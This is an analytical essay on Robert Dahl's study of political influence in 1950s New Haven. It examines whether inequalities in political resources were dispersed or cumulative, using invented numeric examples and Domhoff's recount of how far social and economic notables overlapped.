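# Dispersed and Cumulative Inequalities: Dahl's New Haven and the Overlap of Notables with Political Leaders

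## New Haven in the 1950s and the dispute over who runs a city

*Who Governs?* (1961) is a study of political influence in New Haven, Connecticut, by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl wanted to know who governs in a city where nearly every adult may vote but people differ greatly in wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials. On his account, the same few people held the wealth, the social standing and the public offices before about 1840. A century later, different people led in each, a condition he called dispersed inequality. He concluded that no single elite governed New Haven in the 1950s. Several sets of leaders with different resources shared influence, a system he described as pluralist, but he wrote that the city was still a long way from political equality.

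Dahl was writing against research, much of it by sociologists, that had found businessmen running American cities from behind the elected officials. His book won a prize as the year's best work of political science and quickly became one of the most quoted in the social sciences, according to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, an opponent who went back to New Haven's archives to dispute Dahl's findings. Domhoff surveys the dispute in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*.

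### Equal votes, unequal resources

New Haven lies on the coast about 80 miles east of New York City. Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* puts its 1960 population at roughly 160,000. Its best-known institution is Yale University, where Dahl taught. Its citizens were equals in the voting booth. Most adults could vote, and a fairly high proportion did. Two parties ran competing slates, and the count was honest apart from occasional tampering with absentee ballots.

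People in New Haven had very different amounts of what Dahl calls "political resources", meaning anything a person can use to sway another person's choices, such as money, votes, office, standing or information. *Who Governs?* opens with figures on wealth, income and education. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of the city's taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. Median family income in 1949 was about $2,700 a year. One family in forty had $10,000 or more, and over one in five had less than $1,000. The average adult had finished the ninth grade. In one ward nearly half the adults had been to college, and in another only one in thirty had.

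Most of the fifty owners in the property figure were corporations, including sixteen manufacturers, nine retail or wholesale businesses, six private utilities and five banks. An electric company, United Illuminating, had the largest assessment, at $22 million. The figure therefore shows how concentrated property was among firms, and it bears on the power of individuals only through the people who ran those firms. It also badly understates the holdings of Yale, which ranked tenth, at $3.6 million, because much of its property was exempt from tax. John Day Jackson, one of the few individuals who stood out on the list, owned and published both of the city's newspapers, so he had a second resource, control over information, in addition to his property.

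Dahl thought the problem had grown more acute over the country's history. The framers of the Constitution in 1787 worried, if anything, about too much equality, since a society of equals might have no check on a rash majority. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in Andrew Jackson's time, believed Americans were more equal in fortune and intellect than people anywhere else in the world. By the end of the nineteenth century, after industry had arrived, the British observer James Bryce counted more gigantic fortunes in America than in any other country, yet he found the belief in equality as strong as ever. It was still strong in Dahl's day, when at least 96 per cent of several hundred registered voters surveyed in two cities agreed that democracy is the best form of government and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. Dahl asked what such beliefs could mean when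 the resources for influence were so unequal.

Political writers disagreed about who governs. Some held that competing parties do, with the consent voters give them at elections. Others saw parties as collections of interest groups and explained most government action as the result of struggles among those groups. An older view, which Dahl traced to Machiavelli, gave much more weight to the skilled politician, who uses parties and groups for his own ends. Another view, popular among Europeans who had watched the rise of Nazism, held that industrial life produces rootless masses, whom unscrupulous leaders both pander to and exploit. Dahl spent the most effort on the view that a social and economic elite governs from behind democratic institutions. He admitted that this view was appealing, because if property, income, status and knowledge are all sources of influence, and a few people have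 far more of them than everyone else, rule by those few seems the natural result.

### The view Dahl opposed

Two books by Robert and Helen Lynd on "Middletown", their name for Muncie, Indiana, had made this view familiar. The Lynds first studied the town in 1924 and 1925, and Robert Lynd returned in June 1935 to see what the Depression had changed. According to Paul Murray's encyclopedia entry on the second book, *Middletown in Transition*, the Lynds reported that a "business class" dominated local affairs, while the working classes had little power and seldom voiced their grievances. One family, the Balls, directly employed about a tenth of the town's workers and supported many of its leading institutions. The second study had thinner evidence than the first, because Lynd spent only three months in the field and relied on well-informed locals. Muncie is also a doubtful guide to New Haven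 because it was a town of about fifty thousand people with few immigrants, whereas immigrant voters were central to Dahl's account of how power had changed hands in New Haven.

Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) turned local power into a research field. It studied "Regional City", which everyone knew was Atlanta. Hunter had been a social worker there, and he lost his post in 1948 after letting a presidential candidate use his agency's building for a speech against segregation. He returned as a graduate student to find out where the city's policies came from.

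As Domhoff describes it in *Atlanta*, Hunter began with lists of 175 leaders in business, government, civic work and high society. Fourteen people who knew the city well picked the top leaders from the lists, and Hunter kept the forty with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them, asking who mattered most, how well they knew one another and what the city's main issues were. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers. Researchers later named this the reputational method.

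Most of Hunter's respondents believed that a small number of people held power in Atlanta, chiefly the owners, top executives and lawyers of its largest businesses. These men lived in the same neighborhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A new policy usually began as talk among friends over lunch. They tried it out on other circles of businessmen, took it to a private discussion club, and perhaps planted a story in the newspaper. The public heard of a formal proposal only when the matter was nearly settled. When asked for the city's two main issues, 23 of 26 leaders named a downtown business association's plan for growth, while Black leaders named schools and housing. Hunter described several "pyramids" of power rather than one man or clique in command, with different crowds of businessmen taking the lead on different questions.

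C. Wright Mills made a related argument about the whole country. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that the major national decisions had come to be made by the heads of the large corporations, the executive branch and the military. In his view, power came from positions in these institutions, and people who held them could turn one advantage into another, so the rich gained power more easily than the poor, and people with status had easier access to opportunities for wealth. Dahl would report nearly the opposite for New Haven. But Mills placed the upper classes of towns and cities below his elite, so no finding about one city could refute him.

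Dahl objected to the evidence Hunter and Mills used. In a 1958 article, which Domhoff quotes, he found it "astounding" that neither had seriously tried to test his hypothesis against a range of specific cases. Hunter had collected opinions about who was powerful, but a reputation for power may reflect publicity or one past success. Mills had relied heavily on who held which position and how those people were connected, which does not show who prevailed when they disagreed. Dahl and his allies wanted researchers to trace who had shaped actual decisions.

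The objection to Hunter is fair, though later work on Atlanta weakened it. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist on Dahl's side of the argument, repeated the reputational study some years later and recovered 23 of Hunter's top 27 names. He also studied decisions and found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one field of policy. Clarence Stone then followed Atlanta's urban renewal program from 1950 to 1970 and found that city officials helped downtown business stay united while discouraging neighborhood groups. Domhoff calls the outcome "a complete vindication for Hunter". Jennings was more guarded. He concluded that the method was neither infallible nor as misleading as its critics said, and that it did identify people who mattered in the city's decisions. This does not prove that they ruled the city. And a business elite could have run Atlanta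 without one running New Haven. Dahl himself allowed that some communities had probably fitted this pattern and that some might still.

Dahl pointed out that anyone who thought the wealthy still ruled New Haven had to suppose that they did so in secret. The city's old patricians had held the public offices themselves, but by the 1950s mayors and party chairmen rarely came from the ranks of wealth and social standing, in New Haven or in most other cities. Scholars and reporters elsewhere seemed to have had little trouble uncovering secret rule, yet none of the prominent citizens Dahl's team interviewed in New Haven even hinted at it. This is strong evidence against a group that met and gave instructions, but weaker evidence against a quieter sort of power, in which officials never raise a proposal because they expect business to defeat it. Dennis Wrong, reviewing the book in *Democracy's Power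 Structure* (1962), made much the same point. He thought that people's convictions about what would happen if someone made certain demands were themselves evidence about power, even if nobody had tested them.

The dispute concerned the prospects for reform as well as method. If elected officials only serve the upper classes, winning an election changes little, and reform has to wait for economic change or revolution. But if office and popularity with voters are themselves sources of influence, a reforming coalition can win power peacefully and use it.

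### How Dahl studied the city

From 1957 to 1959, Dahl and his colleagues held nearly fifty long interviews with people who had taken an active part in the city's decisions. They also carried out surveys, and one associate spent a year working inside City Hall. They concentrated on three fields of public decision, which Dahl called issue-areas: party nominations, urban redevelopment and the public schools. Redevelopment was then the city's largest undertaking. The mayor, Richard Lee, was rebuilding much of downtown, and his administration was the most popular and aggressive in New Haven's history, according to Wrong.

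The place and time affected what the team could observe. Lee had once worked for Yale, and Wrong suspected that a respected Yale professor got unusually good access to the people around Lee, though he did not think this invalidated the results. He thought it was a more serious limit that Dahl had mostly studied municipal government. Private firms also make decisions with large consequences for a city, such as where to put a plant, and these fell largely outside the three issue-areas. Dahl conceded that New Haven was unusual in its long-standing two-party competition and its vigorous leadership in the 1950s. He claimed only to "explore" his question there, since a single city could not settle it.

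Within each issue-area, the researchers used interviews and records to reconstruct particular decisions. They classified people who had successfully initiated or vetoed a policy as leaders. Subleaders, such as party officials and committee members, helped the leaders but had less say. Everyone else was a constituent, whose main resource was the vote. Because the classification depended on what people had done in these decisions, a prominent banker who took no part in them would not count as a leader.

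Dahl called the power to initiate or veto "direct influence", and he found that very few people had much of it and most had almost none. Indirect influence was spread more widely. Elected leaders constantly guess at what voters will accept, and they read election results as approval or disapproval of a policy, as New Haven's leaders did after the elections of 1945 and 1955. A voter who never attends a meeting can therefore still affect what a mayor is willing to propose. Dahl illustrated the two distributions with curves, which he presented as sketches because he had no measurements for them. They show nearly everyone with little direct influence but most citizens with a moderate amount of indirect influence. The few with no indirect influence neither vote nor influence anyone who does.

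Indirect influence makes New Haven look democratic, but it is the hardest part of the scheme to establish because leaders shape the preferences they respond to. If a mayor proposes what voters want, but they want it because he and his allies persuaded them, it is unclear who has influenced whom. Dahl doubted that direct evidence could resolve this and argued that the answer depended on how the leaders related to one another. If the same people lead in every issue-area, or all the leaders come from one social stratum and want the same things, citizens get their information and cues from a single source, and the leaders can pool their money, standing and offices to win public support. If the leaders differ from one area to the next and quarrel in public, citizens hear more than one side, and one group of leaders can partly counter another's persuasion or pressure. Dahl therefore had to find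 out which social strata New Haven's leaders and subleaders came from, whether those strata were the same in nominations, redevelopment and the schools, and what happened when leaders disagreed.

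## What makes inequalities cumulative or dispersed

The first research question Dahl listed in *Who Governs?* (page 7) was whether inequalities in New Haven's political resources were "cumulative" or "noncumulative", meaning whether people who were better off in one resource were also better off in others. He thought the answer mattered because one distribution of resources might encourage oligarchy and another pluralism.

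Page 85 defines both terms more fully. Under cumulative inequality, a person who is much better off than another in one resource is usually better off in almost every other. Dahl's example was the city's old patrician elite, and the resources he listed were wealth, social standing, legitimacy, control over religious and educational institutions, knowledge and office. Under noncumulative or dispersed inequality, people still differ in each resource, but being ahead in one is a poor predictor of being ahead in the others.

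Both definitions describe tendencies, so they allow exceptions. Even if five resources were unrelated, about fifty people in a city of New Haven's size would be in the top fifth for all of them by chance. A few rich, popular and well-connected officeholders would therefore not show that the city's inequalities were cumulative.

### Five citizens and five resources

Five invented citizens, A to E, make the difference easier to see. For each of five resources, one citizen holds 5 units and the others hold 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the order is the same for every resource. A has 5 of everything, B has 4 of everything, and so on down to E, who has 1 of everything. Their totals are 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5, which is cumulative inequality in its purest form. Now shift the order by one place from each resource to the next:

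| Citizen | Money | Standing | Popularity | Office | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 |

Every column still contains a 5, a 4, a 3, a 2 and a 1, so each resource is distributed as unequally as before. But all the totals are now 15.

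The difference matters when people combine their resources. In the same-order city, A and B together have 45 units and the other three have 30, so two people can outweigh a majority. In the rotated city, any three citizens have 45 units and the other two have 30, so a majority always has more.

Most real cities would fall somewhere between these two, and a short formula covers the whole range. It uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure how spread out people's holdings are. Measure each of k resources on a scale that gives it a variance of 1, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of resources. A correlation of 1 means that two resources rise together in a straight line from person to person, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relation. The variance of a sum equals the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair.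 Here there are k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, and on this scale each pair's covariance is the same as its correlation. Therefore:

variance of the total = k + k(k − 1)r

With five resources, the variance is 5 when r is 0 and 21 when r is 0.8, so the standard deviation rises from about 2.2 to about 4.6. People's overall positions are then about twice as far apart, although no single resource is distributed less equally.

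The rotated city is more equal overall than a city with unrelated resources would be. Everyone has the same total, because people ahead in some resources are behind in others by exactly enough to cancel out. This requires an average correlation of −0.25, the lowest possible for five resources. Dahl's definition of noncumulative is much looser, since it only requires resources to be unrelated. When they are, some people will still come out well ahead of others overall.

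The idea that social divisions cut across one another is older than Dahl. In 1908 Arthur Bentley, an early theorist of interest groups, compared American society to a sphere with countless planes passing through it. Each plane divided people in a different way, such as by race, religion or language, and Bentley concluded that no single set of groups could describe the whole society. The political scientist John Manley recounts the comparison in *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), a critique of Dahl's school. A correlation can be drawn as an angle, so unrelated resources are like planes at right angles, and under cumulative inequality the planes nearly coincide. Manley favors Marx's view that the division between those who own the means of production and those who do not matters more than the others. Correlations between holdings of different resources cannot settle whether he is right, because his claim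 is about how much one resource counts.

An average correlation can also hide a cluster. In a new introduction they wrote in 1976 for an earlier book of theirs, Dahl and his fellow pluralist Charles Lindblom said that education, status and access to organizations "tend to cluster with wealth and income", a passage the political scientist Pierson quotes in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015). They were describing the United States, so they were not retracting what Dahl had found in New Haven, but the passage is a reason to look at each pair of resources separately. Suppose that in one city money, education and standing always go together, popularity and office always go together, and people high in one cluster tend to be low in the other, with a correlation of minus two-thirds. The average over all ten pairs is then exactly zero. By the formula, this city is as dispersed as one with five unrelated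 resources, even though it has only two distinct ones.

### Dahl's six characteristics

In chapter 19 (page 228) Dahl spelled out what he meant by dispersed inequality. His six characteristics, in paraphrase, are these:

1. Citizens have many different kinds of resource for influencing officials.
2. Nearly all of these resources are unequally distributed.
3. The people best off in one resource are often badly off in many others.
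4. No one resource dominates the others in most key decisions.
5. A resource is generally effective in some issue-areas or decisions but not in all.
6. Almost nobody is entirely without resources.

The six sentences in the list make separate claims about who holds which resources, how well each resource works, and the least that anyone has. Any one of these claims could be false of a city while the other five were true.

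A town might have only two resources, money and popularity, with the richest people the least popular and the poorest the most popular. Money might matter in building decisions and popularity in party nominations. This town would lack a variety of resources but meet every other condition on the list. Alternatively, the rotated city might gain five more resources that everyone has in equal amounts. Half of its resources would then be equally distributed, contrary to the claim that nearly all are unequal, but nothing else would change.

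In New Haven, the vote was the main resource that people held equally. An equal resource adds the same amount to everyone's total, so the gaps between people stay the same size but become smaller relative to the totals. If the vote is worth 10 units, the totals in the same-order city run from 35 to 15 instead of from 25 to 5. A is still 20 units ahead of E, but has a little over twice as much instead of five times as much.

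When most readers call inequality dispersed, they mean that different people have the most of different resources. The same-order city has no such separation, but it can have all the other characteristics of dispersed inequality. It has five unequal resources, E has at least one unit of each, and different resources may be effective in different issue-areas, with none dominant. Whichever resource matters in a given decision, A has the most of it. Variety in which resources are effective therefore does not spread influence if the same person has the most of every resource.

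Manley omits this point from his definition of "noncumulative" when he summarizes the pluralist position. He takes the word to mean that most people have some resources and that no single asset, such as money, confers excessive power. By that definition the same-order city would count as noncumulative, although A leads in everything and has five times E's total. Manley does say separately that the pluralists found little overlap between elites, but that idea belongs in the definition.

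### How much each resource counts

One resource can come to dominate without any change in who holds what. If each unit of money in the rotated city counts for ten units of anything else, the totals become 60, 51, 42, 33 and 24, which follow the order of wealth. Money could dominate in this way even if it were useless in some areas, such as party nominations, as long as it determined most of the decisions that matter.

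The answer then depends on which decisions count as "key", and James Petras attacked Dahl's choice in *Aseptic Neutrality* (1970). Like Wrong, he objected that Dahl had left out the decisions of private firms, and he added that most people care more about jobs, income and economic growth than about the issues Dahl chose. He also cited Dahl's own remark that the people active in New Haven's politics took the existing social and economic structure as given, "except for minor details". The choice of decisions can reverse the answer. Suppose money determines the outcome of one of three public decisions. If four decisions that only a firm's owners make, such as closing a plant, are added, money determines the outcome of five out of seven.

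However, Dahl's characteristics are about influencing officials, and a firm may not need to influence any to close its own plant. Petras has shown that the list does not fully account for who shapes life in a city, but not that Dahl was wrong about public decisions. To show that, he would have to show money prevailing in those decisions too.

Some people with power over a city may live outside it. Petras quotes the anthropologist W. Lloyd Warner's account of "Yankee City", a New England shoe town. In the industry's early days the owners, managers and workers all lived there, and the community's traditions and opinions restrained the factories. Later, large companies set factory policy in distant offices, and neither the workers nor the town had any say. A table of residents' resources would omit those executives, so it could make the town's inequalities appear more dispersed just as the town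 was losing control of a resource.

According to Pierson, Dahl and Lindblom wrote in their 1976 introduction that they had been wrong to treat businessmen as one interest group among others, because businessmen's role was different in kind and much more powerful. This goes beyond saying that status and education cluster with wealth, since governments might defer to businessmen more than to anyone else even if businessmen had nothing but their businesses.

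Conversely, very unequal resources may make little difference to what governments do. Pierson cites a 2009 study of lobbying by Baumgartner and colleagues, which found "virtually no linkage" between a group's resources and the outcomes. He thinks most political scientists have looked for influence in the wrong places, and he may be right. But the disagreement is about how effective resources are, so data on who has money cannot resolve it.

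The totals in the five-citizen example depend on assumptions about how effective each resource is. Adding resources treats a unit of money as worth a unit of standing. Scaling each resource to a variance of 1 makes the units comparable, but it does not show that they count equally in politics. This scaling also describes wealth poorly when a few holdings are enormous, as they were in New Haven. Ranking people avoids the problem of units, but it puts the richest person just one step ahead of the second richest, however large the gap.

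Using a single total also means assuming that every resource works in every issue-area, but Dahl claimed that most do not. If only money and standing matter in one issue-area, A leads the rotated city with 9 units and D comes last with 3. If only office and information matter in another, C leads with 9 and A comes last with 3. Five citizens with equal totals can therefore be very unequal on every issue. This is closer to what Dahl reported for New Haven, where different people led in different fields.

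Adding also treats resources as substitutes, so money can make up for a lack of standing. But some resources may be of little use without others, as when someone has information but no official will see them. Multiplying the five holdings instead of adding them is a crude way to represent this. In the same-order city, A then scores 3,125 and E scores 1, while everyone in the rotated city scores 120. The more resources depend on one another, the more it matters whether the same people hold them. All these figures count what people have, whether or not they use it. Dahl treated use as a separate question, since a rich man with no interest in politics may have less influence than a poorer man who works at it.

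### The least that anyone has

The claim that almost nobody lacks resources altogether is the easiest to overlook. If a sixth citizen, F, joins the rotated city with no resources at all, resources remain as dispersed among the other five as before. Whoever is best off in one resource is still badly off in others, but F has no means of influencing anybody. The average correlation between resources rises from −0.25 to about 0.29 because F is last in everything. An excluded group can therefore make a city's inequalities more cumulative by the formula even though no one at the top has gained anything.

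The American South had such a group when Dahl was writing. Martin Smith, in *Pluralism and the Paradox of the State*, repeats Richard Merelman's observation that Black people in the South were dying for demanding political and civil rights while pluralists were writing that many centers of power would help secure everyone's consent. Smith thinks the civil rights movement showed that a group with a strong grievance could be shut out of the political process. Nearly every adult in New Haven could vote, so Dahl's claim may have been true of that city but not of the country as a whole.

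The claim is also very modest. A citizen who has only a vote still has a resource, so the claim could be true of a city where many people had almost no influence. Smith states the pluralist position more strongly, saying that people who lack one resource, such as money, often have another, such as votes. In this version resources compensate for one another, which requires that votes can offset some of the influence of money.

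### Equality, mobility and dominance

Dahl wrote that industrial society "dispersed, it did not eradicate" political inequality (page 85). He thought industry had concentrated resources in the country as a whole but had broken up an existing concentration in New Haven. Petras took this as an admission that the city's path was the opposite of the nation's. That is a fair reading, and it limits how far one can generalize from New Haven.

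Growing inequality in one resource does not by itself make inequalities cumulative. Pierson reports that the top 0.01 per cent of Americans accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and for 40 per cent in 2012. Money in politics had become far more concentrated, but these figures do not show whether the donors also had an advantage in office, popularity or information.

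Dispersal, which describes who holds what at one time, is also different from social mobility, which is change in people's positions. An article in The American Prospect explained Dahl's dispersed inequalities by saying that some people had more economic power, some more political power and some more prestige, but that the inequalities "were always shifting". The shifting is an addition to Dahl's idea of dispersal. He asked about change separately, when he asked whether patterns of influence were durable.

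People in a city can change places over time without its inequalities being dispersed, and inequalities can be dispersed even if nobody changes places. Suppose the people in the same-order city change places every ten years, so each spends a decade at the top of everything and a decade in every lower position. After fifty years each has held 75 units, the same as in a rotated city where nobody's position ever changed. But in any given year, one person in the same-order city leads in everything and could use that lead to stay there. In the rotated city, A's family may be the richest for generations without ever leading in office or information.

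In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer drew a related distinction between monopoly and dominance of goods such as money, office, education and medical care. A person or group has a monopoly of a good when they hold it against all rivals. A good is dominant when having it lets people command many other goods. Walzer thought that reformers usually attacked monopoly, such as by sharing out money more evenly, when they should have attacked dominance. If money is dominant, equal shares will not last, and the new inequalities will spread to everything that money can buy.

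Walzer's alternative was "complex equality". When one citizen wins an office that another wanted, the two become unequal in politics, but not in general as long as the office brings its holder no advantage elsewhere, such as better medical care or better schools for their children. Walzer was willing to accept many small monopolies if each stayed within its own sphere.

This resembles dispersed inequality, but Walzer was concerned with how people come to hold a good, while Dahl's definition covers only who holds it. A might lead the same-order city through separate talents for business, friendship and public speaking, without using any advantage to gain another. That would satisfy Walzer's rule, but the inequality would still be cumulative in Dahl's sense. Walzer recognized that the same people might succeed in every sphere but doubted that it would happen. The rotated city could contain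 a dominant good if money can buy office there and A has not yet chosen to buy any. So a count showing that different people hold different resources does not establish that one resource cannot be used to obtain the rest.

Dahl's list uses "dominate" in a different sense, to mean that one resource outweighs the others in decisions. Money could outweigh the others in this way even if it were useless for acquiring popularity or standing. It could also buy a good deal of standing without settling many public questions.

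### A city with many small elites

A harder case for the definition would be a city of 1,000 adults where each of five resources has its own small elite and most people have little of anything. For each resource, ten people hold 96 units each and everyone else holds 1, and no one belongs to two elites. Each elite has nearly half of its resource. Across all five resources, the fifty elite members have 100 units each, and the other 950 people have 5 each.

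Inequality in this city is dispersed by every test so far. The average correlation between resources is about −0.01. If different resources work in different issue-areas and none outweighs the rest, the city also has all six of Dahl's characteristics, because each elite is badly off in four resources and everyone has a little of something. Yet 5% of adults together hold just over half of all resources.

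Dispersal still narrows the gap between each leader and an ordinary citizen. If the same ten people led in all five resources, each would have 480 units, or 96 times as much as an ordinary citizen, instead of 20 times as much. But the ordinary citizen would have 5 units in either case, so any benefit to that citizen from dispersal has to come from the way the elites treat one another.

In chapter 15 of *Who Governs?* (pages 188 and 189), Dahl described two ways in which separate sets of leaders might do so. Leaders whose aims conflict have to settle the conflict through elections, courts or council votes. They are then more likely to appeal to the public and to fit their policies to what they think most people want. Leaders whose aims are compatible can agree to leave one another alone, with each set keeping its own sphere of influence. They are then less likely to appeal to the public, and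 policy serves the leaders and their special followings. Dahl reported that New Haven had independent leaders with separate spheres of influence before 1953, but he did not show that its ordinary citizens held as little as the 950 in the example.

Dahl wrote that the end of elite rule had not led to "the emergence of rule by the people" (page 86). So dispersed inequality is good evidence against a single elite that holds everything, but much weaker evidence that ordinary people have a say.

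The weakness comes from looking mainly at the top. Dahl's claim that people best off in one resource are often badly off in others holds in both the rotated city and the city of small elites, but the two cities differ at the bottom. In the rotated city, E has the least money and the most standing. In the city of small elites, 990 people have the least money, and 950 of them also have the least of everything else. Smith's stronger version, that people without money often have something else to use, therefore holds only in the rotated city. Which city New Haven resembled depends largely on how much a vote was worth to people who had little else. Comparing lists of notables with lists of leaders cannot settle that, because most citizens are on neither list.

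## Social and economic notables: who was counted and how many were both

Dahl wanted to know whether wealth and social standing still went together in the 1950s, as they had among New Haven's old patricians, so he listed the city's high society and its business leaders separately and looked for names on both lists. The separation of these groups was part of a larger theory, which *Through a Glass Darkly* (Stone, 2009) describes as a theory of modernization in which politics became separate from both high society and business leadership, which dispersed power.

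### Dahl's two lists

Dahl took his Social Notables from the 1951, 1958 and 1959 guest lists of a debutante ball, where prominent families present their daughters to society. The ball took place at the New Haven Lawn Club. According to the club's *About the club*, its founders set it up in the late 1800s for the leisure of the "elite class", especially lawn tennis.

An Economic Notable had to meet at least one of four conditions, which Domhoff reproduces:

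1. President or board chairman of a corporation whose property in New Haven was among the city's fifty highest assessments in any year from 1953 to 1957.
2. Owner, alone or in a group, of property in the city assessed at $250,000 or more in those years.
3. Director of at least three sizable firms, meaning firms with property assessed at $250,000 or more, manufacturers with at least 50 employees, or retailers with at least 25.
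4. Director of any New Haven bank.

There were 231 Social Notables and 238 Economic Notables, and 24 names were on both lists. That is about 10 per cent of each list and 5 per cent of the 445 names on one or both.

The four conditions measure control over firms and local property rather than personal wealth. A company president qualified because of what the company owned. A rich heir at the ball who lived on shares in distant corporations and sat on no boards would have been counted as a social notable but not an economic one. The figure of 24 therefore shows how seldom members of high society ran local business, but it may understate how often they were wealthy.

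It also matters whether the 231 were families or individuals. Domhoff calls them families, while Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) treats them as individuals. Business leadership was almost entirely male, and Domhoff's study of the city's company directors found no women. If the 231 were individuals and half of them were women, about 20 per cent of the men at the ball were Economic Notables. But Domhoff's guest count suggests that they were families. He found 198 couples or individuals for 1958 and 1959 alone, and if most of these were couples, they came to well over 231 people.

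A 10 per cent overlap is much larger than chance would produce, because each list covered a tiny part of the population. Only about a third of the notables lived in the city, according to Wolfinger, so the natural comparison is with the whole county, which had roughly 170,000 families if Domhoff's percentages are right. Two lists of this length picked at random would share 231 × 238 / 170,000, or about 0.3, names on average, and Dahl found more than seventy times as many.

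Dahl's result is even compatible with a strong general link between wealth and standing, and so with inequality that is cumulative in his sense. Suppose the lists had been the top of two rankings of every family in the county, by economic position and by social standing, and each list had held about one family in 700. If the rankings came from a bivariate normal distribution, the standard model for a pair of related measurements, with a correlation of 0.6, the expected overlap would be about 10 per cent, the same as Dahl's. A typical family on one list would be in the top 2 or 3 per cent of the other ranking but would still miss the other list. Dahl's real lists were much rougher, so 0.6 is not an estimate for New Haven.

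Wolfinger used the count of 24 people who were both social and economic notables against critics he called "neo-elitists". They argued that an elite can rule by keeping issues from coming up for decision. He accused them of treating the two groups as identical, and he thought the count cast some doubt on this. It does, but their argument requires only that the two groups want the same things from the city, which a count of shared members cannot test.

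### Domhoff's recount

Domhoff, who published his restudy of New Haven in 1978, noted that researchers had found much larger overlaps between social and economic notables in bigger cities. He thought Dahl had defined both groups badly, so he replaced both definitions.

To identify high society, Domhoff used club membership instead of the ball. August Hollingshead and Fredrick Redlich, who studied class and mental illness in New Haven, had concluded in 1958 that a family's clubs were the most accurate guide to its class. Domhoff chose three clubs. The Lawn Club had about 500 local members, the suburban New Haven Country Club about 650, and the Graduate Club, a downtown men's club, a little over 400. He counted anyone in at least one as upper class, which gave him about 1,350 families, nearly six times as many as Dahl had.

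He took the clubs' shared members as evidence that all three served the same class. The Lawn Club shared 113 members with the Graduate Club and 76 with the Country Club. The Country Club and the Graduate Club shared 56, and 17 people belonged to all three. These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, but only about 210 people were in two or more clubs, and five members in six were in just one. About 12 per cent of the Country Club's members were also in the Lawn Club, hardly more than the overlap between Dahl's two lists. Hollingshead and Redlich had described the clubs as "graded" by prestige, so membership in one did not necessarily carry the same standing as membership in another.

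The ball guests were, if anything, more select than the club members. Domhoff found that 70 per cent of the guests in 1958 and 1959 belonged to at least one of the clubs, and 29 per cent belonged to two or more, compared with about 16 per cent of all club members.

Club lists can also include people who are not really upper class. *How to Do Power Structure Research*, a guide on Domhoff's Who Rules America? website, calls them "false positives", gives the example of officeholders with honorary memberships, and says they do little harm in a reasonably large sample. A large sample reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it does not correct errors that all point the same way. The Graduate Club stood on the city's central green, across from the business district. If some businessmen joined because of their jobs, membership was partly a measure of business position,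 and comparing the two would exaggerate the overlap.

Domhoff identified the business community through shared directorships, in which one person sits on the boards of two companies. He started from the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, the city's largest bank, and traced the connections among businesses with at least $1 million in assets in 1959. He also included the five law firms with four or more partners. The network contained 54 of the million-dollar companies, out of a total he gives as 69 in one place and 60 in another. Of its 416 people, 97 lived outside the New Haven area, leaving 319 local directors and law partners. The bank had the most connections, with 52 links to 28 organizations.

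Domhoff denied that the bank was at the center of his network only because he had started there. He was probably right, since he counted every organization's connections to every other. But his method left out companies that shared no directors with the rest. If the heads of those companies were also less likely to belong to clubs, the network would make business leaders look more socially prominent than they were.

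Domhoff then checked the 319 local people against the club lists, and 56 per cent were in at least one club. Among the 91 who sat on two or more boards, 80 per cent were in a club and 40 per cent were in two, which implies that a little under half of those with a single position were in a club. The bank's board was almost entirely upper class by this test, with 24 of its 25 directors in a club. Membership was 90 per cent among the fifteen men on four or more boards and 76 per cent among the twenty-five on three, but both groups are small. Of the 132 people in the network who met none of his tests of upper-class standing, 42 per cent were treasurers, managers or vice-presidents who sat only on their own company's board.

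He also checked Dahl's original list of 238 Economic Notables and found that 43 per cent belonged to at least one of the three clubs. Among the 139 who were also in his business network, the figure was 70 per cent, which means that only about five of the other 99 were members. Dahl's list therefore combined two very different groups. The larger group was connected through company boards and mostly belonged to the clubs, while the smaller held property or bank directorships and included almost no club members.

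The table gives the overlap under each set of definitions. The numbers marked "about" come from Domhoff's percentages.

| Economic group | Social group | In both | Share of economic group | Share of social group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's 238 Economic Notables | 231 families at the ball | 24 | 10% | 10% |
| Dahl's 238 Economic Notables | About 1,350 club families | About 102 | 43% | 8% |
| 319 local directors and law partners | About 1,350 club families | About 179 | 56% | 13% |
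| 91 local people on two or more boards | About 1,350 club families | About 73 | 80% | 5% |

Most of the difference between Dahl and Domhoff comes from how they defined social standing. Replacing the ball list with the club list raises the overlap from 10 to 43 per cent of Dahl's Economic Notables. Then replacing Dahl's business list with the whole network raises it only to 56 per cent. The club list was bound to catch more businessmen because it was nearly six times as long as the ball list. It produced only about four times as many matches, however, so Economic Notables were slightly rarer among club families than among families at the ball.

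The last column shows, as Domhoff's percentages do not, that most members of high society by his definition did not lead businesses, although business leaders usually belonged to high society. This is partly because the network was small. Its 319 people would have made up only 24 per cent of the club families even if all of them had belonged, and they actually made up 13 per cent.

However, the length of the social list explains only part of the difference. About 210 people belonged to two or more clubs, slightly fewer than the number of families at the ball. They included about 36 of the 91 people on several boards, whereas Dahl found 24 Social Notables among 238 Economic Notables. So even with a social list as short as Dahl's, a much larger share of the best-connected businessmen belonged to high society than he found among Economic Notables. This is good evidence for Domhoff's claim that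 New Haven had a core of business leaders with high social standing.

### Domhoff's objections to the original lists

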